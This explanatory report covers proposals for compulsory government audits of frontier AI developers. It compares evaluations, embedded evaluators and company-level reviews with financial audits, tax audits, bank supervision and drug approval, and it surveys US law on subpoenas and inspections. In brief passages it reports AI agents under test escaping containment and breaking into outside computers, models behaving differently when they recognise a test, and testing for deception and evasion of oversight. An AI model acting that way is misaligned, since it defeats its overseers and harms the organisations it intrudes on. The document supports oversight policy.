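# Government audits of AI companies and large language models, and how audit duties could be tied to investor funding

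## What it means to audit an AI company

An audit is an independent check of a company's claims, controls or systems against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Accountants have audited the finances of large companies for more than a century. Safety audits of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are much newer and have so far been mostly voluntary. During 2026, lawmakers in several countries took up proposals to make these audits compulsory. Another idea is to make a company's access to investors depend on its audit.

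### The models and their makers

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers determined through training. The developer runs enormous quantities of text through the program, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. In further rounds of training, the developer rewards the kinds of answers and actions it wants. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

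Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing. Nobody wrote them by hand, and an auditor can't read them line by line the way they can read a bank's lending rules. An outsider mostly has to run the model and watch it to learn what it will do.

Many models now work as agents, which connect to other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers also use their own models this way, often before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. Most leading companies also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

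A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually define frontier developers by computing power and revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses performance instead, and counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. In late 2026, frontier developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September, as did the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

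### Five kinds of check

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI system, and the differences matter once a law hangs on the word.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before it released GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI arranged for outside groups to measure how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive or evade oversight, and how much it could help with laboratory work and hacking. These measurements may serve as evidence in an audit, but someone still has to judge what they imply about the company's claims.

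METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, took that further step in a review published in May. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that there was very little chance of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development. METR read the argument alongside material that Anthropic had not made public, and found in its original review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding was about the quality of the argument, so the conclusion could still be true. Unlike a financial audit, the review had no settled outside standard to measure the company against.

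Inspection differs from both because an official acts under legal power and does not need the company's consent. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that on 24 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office used new powers to send leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices. Demanding documents is a milder form of inspection than entering the premises.

In certification, a body attests that a product or organization meets a published standard, and the holder can show the certificate to customers. For example, manufacturers choose to pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organization, because buyers avoid goods without its mark. Licensing is the strictest, since the state forbids an activity until it gives permission. American drug companies may not sell a new medicine without prior approval. Brundage and colleagues trace this rule to 1937,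 when a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

A company with a bad audit report can carry on as before unless someone attaches a consequence to the report. If a bad report keeps the company from raising money, the audit works somewhat like a license, at least for a company that cannot fund its next model from its own earnings.

### Auditing a model and auditing a company

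An auditor can examine a model or the company that builds and runs it. For example, an evaluator might test a model a week before release and find that it reliably refuses to help with weapons. That finding may be sound, but it doesn't show whether the company's engineers have spent months using a version without those refusals, or whether the weights are stored on a poorly secured server.

Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from such a part an "abstraction error". They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and the way a company governs itself, so a good result on one component does not show that the overall risk is low. They write as advocates, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit to promote such audits. But evaluators who test models for a living have come to a similar view. Apollo Research's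 *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise during internal deployment, long before that checkpoint exists. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Models can also show signs of recognizing a test, which makes their good behavior harder to interpret.

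For the company-level assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw working text that a model produces before it answers. The developers also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. METR intends to repeat the assessment at intervals, whether or not a developer is about to release a product.

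Model tests still have some advantages over company audits. They have a definite object, other testers can repeat them, and they cost less than reviewing a company's records. A company auditor needs much wider access and has to use more judgment about what is good enough. A company audit is best understood as including model tests and adding to them. Company audits also seem a better fit for a funding condition, because investors put their money into the company and bear the consequences of its failures, including those that involve no released model.

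### How outsiders check developers today

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of the official testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, first announced in 2024, continue in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model could do without them.

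Brundage and colleagues report that through this testing the two institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the stated aim of the American agreements is "voluntary product improvements", and a developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

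A government that has no such agreement may see very little. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access to it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concludes that European regulators depended on companies volunteering. The EU's position has improved since its enforcement powers took effect that August, though a power to demand documents is not the same as hands-on testing.

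Nonprofits and private laboratories do the rest, and much of what the public learns about their work comes from the developers' own documents, mainly system cards, which are reports that companies publish with new models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts and tested systems at a single point in time, though the systems kept changing. Some system cards did not name the evaluators.

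Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, judge the independence of such work by who selects and pays the outsiders, who sets the scope and methods, who grants access, and who decides what happens to the results. Access matters most in their account, because whoever controls it can block everything else. Evaluators can therefore depend on companies even without being paid by them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, but it needs companies to let it in and has used computing credits that they supplied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says that evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, is secondhand, but evaluators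 who need repeat access have a clear incentive to avoid upsetting the companies.

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design.

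OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the project, it promised them items such as model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security or intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo's assessors can speak to, while Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is more favorable, calling the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but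 also finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the limits on its own work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Two companies made similar promises within days of each other but delivered quite different things, and no outside authority had standing to object. Either company could also narrow its terms next year.

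### What outsiders cannot confirm

An AI developer knows far more about its models than the public, the state or investors do, and has reasons to present them well. Kahn (2026) writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that outsiders have to trust what the laboratories say about their own tests. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed evidence that their products did harm. Even without bad faith, a developer may miss a fault or have little incentive to look for one.

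Publishing everything would not be a good remedy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. This argument is convenient for a company, but it is largely correct, since a detailed account of how a safeguard fails would show people how to defeat it. Other industries usually handle this problem by letting an auditor, a trusted outsider, see the confidential material and publish a conclusion.

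If investors, too, cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful company pays for its precautions while the careless one makes the same claims and spends less. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI markets unless a credible check reveals the difference.

Events in 2026 turned the auditing of AI companies from a specialist concern into a political one. In several cases, AI agents under test or in training reached outside the systems meant to contain them and broke into the computers of businesses and public bodies. Leading developers then committed to independent assessment, and an Australian parliamentary committee recommended safety audits with access to company systems, as UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* reports.

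### A regulator and a condition on funding

The proposal would give a regulator the legal power to audit frontier developers, or to require an audit by someone it approves, so that access no longer depended on an invitation. It would also make a developer's ability to raise money depend on the audit. Neither part exists in full in the United States. The White House accord creates no legal duty, and California has decided to register auditors without requiring developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

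The two parts can also exist separately. A regulator could enforce audits with fines alone. Investors could also insist on audits without a regulator, and Brundage told Kahn that they might, because of the large sums they now invest and the lawsuits that could follow if a publicly traded developer had neglected its risks. The question is somewhat urgent because both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public.

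Mandatory audits have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. The effect of tying audits to funding depends on whether a company must pass the audit or only undergo it. A rule that only required an audit before a company raised money would give investors information and leave the decision to them. If the company had to pass, the auditor's judgment and the standard behind it would determine whether it could raise the money at all.

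## What financial audits, tax audits and bank supervision offer as models

A government that wants to audit frontier developers can copy older systems in which accountants audit companies' financial statements, tax officials audit tax returns, and examiners supervise banks. Each system needs rules for who reports the facts, who checks them, who pays, what standard applies and what happens after a bad finding. These rules differ mostly because each system places a different amount of trust in the company.

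### Financial audits

In a financial audit, the company's own managers draw up accounts of what it owns, owes, earns and spends, and the auditor checks them. An American listed company chooses and pays a private accounting firm to do the audit every year. The standard is generally accepted accounting principles, a large body of rules that determine, for example, when a company may count a signed contract as revenue.

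Financial auditors test samples of a company's records for material errors, meaning errors that a reasonable investor would probably care about. Many start with a rule of thumb that sets the threshold at about 5 percent of pre-tax profit. If a company had $1 billion in pre-tax profit, errors totaling less than about $50 million would usually not change the auditor's conclusion, although a smaller error could still be material if it turned a loss into a profit or concealed a crime. The auditor might then pull a few dozen invoices from thousands, match each one to a delivery record and a payment, and write to banks and customers to confirm what they hold or owe.

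The auditor gives its conclusion as an opinion. A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, that the accounts contain no material error. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts apart from a stated problem, and in an adverse opinion it rejects them as a whole. An auditor that cannot get enough evidence declines to give an opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities sales and company disclosure, generally won't accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. Most disputes therefore end with the company correcting its figures before the auditor signs.

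### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of clean audit opinions from Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron had kept debts and bad investments off its balance sheet by moving them into partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer. A month before the bankruptcy, it corrected its accounts, erasing nearly $600 million of profit reported since 1997. Andersen had also sold Enron consulting services, which gave the firm a further reason to keep the client happy.

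Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. WorldCom, a telecommunications company and another Andersen client, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

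The act extended the yearly check to the procedures that produce the accounts. Under section 404(a), managers must state each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. One simple control is a rule that the employee who approves a new supplier can't also pay it. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must attest to the managers' assessment. A material weakness is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error reaching the financial statements. If the managers or the auditor find one, the managers may not call the controls effective and must tell investors, but the company can go on trading. Congress later exempted smaller companies from 404(b), mainly because of the cost.

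This pairing of a statement by managers with an outside check of their controls is probably the part of financial auditing that would transfer best to AI. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to use a new model internally until staff have tested it for dangerous capabilities. Under a rule like 404(a), its managers would state each year whether that procedure had worked. Under a rule like 404(b), an auditor would pick forty checkpoints from the computing cluster's logs and look for a record that each was tested before its first internal use. The auditor could find violations without judging how dangerous any of the models was.

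### The board that inspects the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review the same winter Enron collapsed. For auditors of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and can punish them. The SEC oversees the board. A fee on listed companies and brokers provides most of its money, $306 million for 2026 according to the SEC (2026).

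The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors select particular audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and review parts of the auditor's working papers. Their most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The firm has 30 days to contest a draft of the report before the board publishes it. Criticisms of a firm's quality control become public only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as happened with two reports that the PCAOB (2026) expanded in September.

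The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency rose for several years and then fell steeply. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*, those for 2023 from the PCAOB, and those for the latest two years from Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) together audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value.

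| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, according to *PCAOB inspection reports* by CAQ, an industry body for auditors. The industry has an interest in drawing this distinction, but it is sound. Still, investors pay for audits because they want someone to have checked the accounts, and in 2023 the inspectors thought that nearly half of the audits they selected lacked enough evidence. Deficiency rates also vary widely by type of firm. In 2025 they were 34 and 33 percent for BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms after the Big Four, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant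 improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four down to between 14 and 17 percent, but they reached 8 percent. Ernst & Young alone went from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025, and the author puts the probability of chance producing that last drop at 1 in 6,000. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but he admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential. Better auditing or a different choice of audits to inspect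 might also explain the drop. Canada had no similar improvement that year. Its regulator found significant problems in 23 percent of files in 2025, compared with 24 percent in 2024 (CPAB, 2026), though the two countries count differently.

Recent events at the board help explain the suspicion. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have merged the board into the SEC, but CFO Dive reports that the provision was dropped before the bill became law. The SEC has since removed four of the board's five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million, and *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut to $350 million for 2027. The SEC and the board brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025,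 a third fewer than the year before, and penalties fell by 66 percent, according to the Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026).

The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on the firms' own quality control. The SEC approved rule changes in this direction on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). He has also proposed using the firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, which he said could let the board inspect more of them (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). The board now has a "superintelligence unit" as well, but it deals with the use of AI in audits of listed companies (Umesh, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, 2026), not with audits of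 AI developers.

The PCAOB's published deficiency rates are a useful model for an AI regulator because they let anyone compare auditors, which people can't do just by knowing which auditor a company chose. But the board's dedicated fee did not protect its independence, because the SEC approves its budget and can replace its members. An AI audit board with the same structure would have the same weakness.

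### Tax audits

A taxpayer also states the facts on a tax return, but tax authorities trust that statement much less. In the United States, employers report wages and banks report interest to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Computers compare these reports with the return and flag any mismatch before an examiner looks at it.

IRS estimates for 2014 to 2016 show that taxpayers misreport far less of their income when the IRS has records of it from third parties. They misreported about 1 percent of wage income, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from at each payment, but about 55 percent of income on which third parties send the IRS little or nothing, such as the takings of a small cash business. A field experiment in Denmark found the same pattern.

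Matching can't settle everything, so the IRS chooses some returns for a full audit. A computer scores each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax due, using a formula the IRS derives from audits of randomly chosen returns. Random audits waste effort on honest people, but they can reveal kinds of cheating that examiners would miss if they looked only where they expected trouble. They also prevent taxpayers from being certain that a return will escape an audit, however they arrange it.

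IRS examiners are public employees, paid with public money. They can summon documents and testimony from the taxpayer and from the taxpayer's bank or suppliers, and a court will enforce the summons. They check returns against the tax code. If they find an underpayment, the taxpayer owes the missing tax with interest and often a penalty, typically 20 percent of the underpayment, or 75 percent for fraud. The taxpayer can appeal within the agency and then in court. Under one IRS program, some large corporations disclose transactions during the year and settle disputed points before they file.

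There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could audit all of them. It could use the tax authorities' mix of random and risk-based selection to decide what to examine inside each company. For example, the regulator could pick a past date at random and demand a list of every model that staff were running that day, with the test results that existed for each at the time. It could also select models based on risk, such as any that had set off an internal alarm. Because any date could be chosen, a developer would find this much harder to prepare for than a scheduled review of its newest product.

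All of this depends on having enough examiners. IRS revenue from audits fell by 35 percent in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion, and by January 2026 the agency had lost almost 10,000 of its audit and collection staff since fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The IRS opened 26 percent fewer examinations of people with incomes above $400,000. Some of the lost revenue may return as open cases close. The agency's legal powers did not change in that period, but it did much less with them. A government that employed its own AI auditors would run the same risk, and would have to compete with AI companies to replace the staff it lost.

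### Bank supervision

American bank supervisors collect detailed financial reports from banks every quarter and assign teams of government examiners to the largest banks year-round, often working inside the bank. These examiners read internal reports, question staff and grade the bank on matters such as its capital, its management and its ability to meet withdrawals. Banks must meet fixed rules, such as minimum capital, and the much looser requirement that they be "safe and sound". They pay much of the cost of supervision through fees that the agencies set, but they can't choose their examiners.

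Examiners who find a problem usually tell the bank privately to fix it by a deadline. If that fails, the agency can impose a formal order, fine the bank, remove its executives or, at the extreme, close it. The grades and most findings are confidential by law. Secrecy encourages bankers to be open with examiners and keeps a poor grade from starting a run by depositors.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, shows how bank supervision can fail. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, mostly because start-ups deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In November 2021 Federal Reserve examiners identified serious weaknesses in its planning for sudden withdrawals. They lowered its grade for management the following summer and began to prepare an enforcement agreement. The agreement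 was still unfinished on 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct that April. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

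Two more facts about Silicon Valley Bank are relevant to tying audits to funding. KPMG gave the bank's accounts a clean opinion two weeks before the collapse. The accounts followed the rules, and their notes disclosed that one large group of bonds was worth about $15 billion less than the value on the balance sheet. But an opinion on whether the accounts were accurate did not cover the risk that depositors might all leave at once. On 8 March, the bank announced that it would raise $2.25 billion from investors, who could not lawfully see the examiners' findings.

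Resident bank examiners are the closest existing parallel to the embedded evaluators Anthropic admitted in October, though the evaluators, unlike examiners, need the company's consent. The model suits AI because much of the risk arises inside the company between releases. Its secrecy would be a problem for a funding condition, since investors need to know at least an audit's conclusion to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings also show why any AI regime would need deadlines with automatic consequences, so that examiners don't have to build a new case for each step.

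### Approval before sale

Financial audits, tax audits and bank supervision all let a company keep operating while it is checked. Medicine licensing instead makes a company wait for approval before it can sell a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which tests are compulsory and the regulator can veto a product based on the results. A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then on people, in trials that the regulator can follow, and submits a very large file. After approval, the regulator can still demand further trials, change the label or withdraw the drug.

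The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Firms test more than they otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers, because their sales depend on the outcome. A firm with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

But the arrangement rests on conditions that medicine meets. A molecule stays the same after approval. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate their frequency from trials. Hospitals, insurers and funding bodies would notice a firm that tested or sold a new drug in secret. Carpenter and Ezell consider frontier AI a poor fit because the product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms or estimate their likelihood, the harms may spread from one place to another, and many separate parties build and run a system. They do suspect that approval works best in an industry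 with few firms, and frontier AI has very few.

If a developer had to pass an audit as a condition of funding, failing would block its financing instead of the release of its model. This avoids having to define the product, since a company and a sale of shares are both easy to identify. But the veto could easily come at the wrong time, because a developer that had already raised its money could release a dangerous model without returning to investors for a year or more.

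### How well the models fit AI

Financial auditors can catch lies partly because of double-entry bookkeeping. A bookkeeper records each transaction twice, once for where the money came from and once for where it went, and the totals must agree. A company that invents a sale must therefore also invent a matching payment or debt, which the supposed bank or customer can contradict. A developer can state that its staff tested a model thoroughly and found little danger without making any matching entry, and usually no outsider has a record to check the statement against. Some outsiders do have relevant records. Cloud providers have invoices for the computing power a developer used, which would help an auditor confirm the size of a training run, and large customers have logs of how a model behaved for them. But most safety claims are more like the income of a cash business, which misreports half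 of it, than like wages, which an employer also reports.

Sampling also works less well for AI models than for accounts. An auditor who draws *n* items at random and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 clean invoices, that limit is roughly 1 percent, which is good enough for accounts because small errors usually add up to small sums. To show with the same confidence that a model gives usable weapons instructions in fewer than one reply in a million, an auditor would need about three million harmless replies, and the result would hold only for requests like those in the sample. People who attack safeguards don't choose their requests at random, and once one finds a wording that works, others can copy it. Materiality has a similar problem, since no percentage of profit corresponds to a small chance of a catastrophe.

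These objections apply more strongly to claims about what a model will do than to claims about what the company did, such as whether it ran a test on a given date, restricted access to the weights or followed up an alarm. The company's actions leave records that an auditor can sample using ordinary methods. An audit regime that began with the company's controls would therefore be more reliable, but investors would learn only that the developer followed its procedures, which might be inadequate.

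AI safety also has no counterpart to generally accepted accounting principles. Until one exists, an auditor can audit a developer against its own safety framework, but a developer that promised very little would pass easily.

The remaining difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, so an accurate audit of them stays accurate. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the rest. A funding condition would need some rule of this kind, or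 a company could raise money using an audit of a model it had already replaced.

Accounting, however, had no agreed rules either when auditing began. Britain required companies to appoint auditors in 1844 but did not say how to value a railway or calculate a profit. In 1917 the Federal Reserve published some of the first national guidance for American auditors, which had started as an internal memorandum at Price Waterhouse. In 1938 it emerged that managers at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including warehouse stock that the auditors had not inspected and were not expected to. The next year the profession made it normal practice to attend stock counts and to check with customers by letter. America's present accounting standards board was not set up until 1973.

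This history shows that audits can start before standards are finished, but the time involved is less reassuring. Accountants had decades, thousands of companies to learn from, and a series of frauds that cost investors money but were survivable for everyone else. AI auditors will have only a few companies to learn from, and will learn slowly if each company keeps its audit findings private.

To speed this up, Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* recommends an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision, as FINRA does for American brokers. Developers would sit on its board alongside independent directors and lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules. The people who understand the systems best would then set the standard, but they would be setting it for their own employers. Accounting firms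 had a similar arrangement, in which they policed one another, and it did not prevent the Enron scandal. The paper accepts that capture by industry is a real danger but argues that every alternative, including the present lack of rules, is also vulnerable to it.

A designer doesn't have to choose a single model, since the useful parts of each are separable.

| Model | Who checks, and who pays | What follows a bad finding | What it contributes | Where it fits AI badly |
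|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | A private firm that the company hires and pays; a public board inspects the firm | Corrected accounts, or disclosure of weak controls to investors | Signed statements by managers, an outside check of controls, public grades for auditors | No agreed rules, no double entry, no clear measure of materiality |
| Tax audit | State examiners; the public pays | Tax, interest and penalties, with a right of appeal | Power to demand documents, matching against outside records, random selection | Few outsiders hold records that could confirm a safety claim |
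| Bank supervision | Resident state examiners; banks pay much of the cost through fees | Private demands, then formal orders, fines or closure | Continuous access and a ladder of penalties | Investors can't see the findings, and examiners may act too slowly |
| Approval before sale | The firm runs and pays for tests; the regulator judges them | The product stays off the market | A strong reason to test well before acting | Products keep changing, and nobody can list all the harms |

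## Which companies and models a regulator could reach

For now, a regulator of frontier AI would know which companies to check, just as accountants, tax examiners and bank supervisors know whom to check. Training a leading model takes a data center full of specialized chips and costs far more than an individual could pay, so only a few companies do it. They have premises an inspector can visit, officers who can sign statements and answer for them, and revenue to pay fines. They also keep detailed records, because hundreds of engineers can't share a computing cluster without logs of who ran what.

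The small number of developers may also affect how involved the state gets in auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and failures could badly harm outsiders, but the study did not measure whether regimes with more government auditing worked better.

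The US Constitution also protects a company's records much less than a private person's. Most of the leading cases are decades old and involve salt, junkyards or pesticides, so anyone applying them to AI developers has to argue by analogy.

### Handing over records

The Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to be witnesses against themselves in criminal cases, but it does not give corporations this right. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a company officer tried to use the amendment to resist a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The Supreme Court reasoned that the state may examine corporations' books because it creates them.

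Randy Braswell, who controlled two small companies, argued that handing over their books would incriminate him personally, because it would confirm that the records existed and were genuine. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a majority of the Supreme Court ruled that he held the books as the companies' agent and had to produce them. If he had run the same business as a sole proprietor, he could have claimed the protection against self-incrimination.

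The company's legal form makes little difference. The Supreme Court applied the rule to a three-person law partnership in 1974, and a Justice Department brief (2019) quotes a trial court that extended it to limited liability companies. The rule would probably also apply to an AI developer with a nonprofit parent or another unusual structure.

Under these cases, a developer's head of safety could not withhold the company's test logs, even if they showed her ignoring a warning. She could still refuse to answer questions about her own conduct if the answers might incriminate her. The company could also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, because attorney-client privilege covers corporations. A developer might therefore ask lawyers to run its incident reviews, which would protect the lawyers' advice but not the underlying logs.

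Agencies can issue many subpoenas without first going to a judge. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers on how they were obeying an earlier order. The agency could do this without evidence of a violation, as long as it had legal authority for the inquiry, the demand was reasonably definite, and the information was relevant to its purpose. A company can contest such a demand in court before it suffers any penalty.

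An AI regulator's most useful power would probably be the subpoena, which would let it demand a developer's records of internal use and testing without first suspecting wrongdoing. A demand for "everything about safety" might fail because it is too vague. The regulator also couldn't obtain logs that nobody kept, so the audit law would need to specify which records developers must keep.

### Entering the premises

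The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho contractor turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed one. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the business under a general, neutral inspection plan, and does not need to suspect a violation. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be unannounced.

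An AI inspector would need the company's consent or a warrant of this kind to see how staff guard the servers holding a model's weights. This is a small burden for a regulator with a handful of companies to visit.

Closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect inspections, are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspection must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must make inspections regular and certain enough to substitute for a warrant.

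The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) makes this exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an operator who refused risked six months in jail. The Court struck down the rule 5–4 because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had recognized as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little says the decision appears to restrict the exception.

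A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because, unlike a hotel, it poses an inherent danger to the public. But AI has almost no history of government oversight, which was central to how the Court described the exception. Writing a warrant procedure into the law would be safer than depending on this argument. A fixed inspection schedule would help in either case. The Court had approved a mining law that required at least four inspections a year, whereas the Los Angeles rule let officers choose which hotels to search and when. An AI regulator could still examine randomly chosen records during each inspection.

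### Trade secrets and free speech

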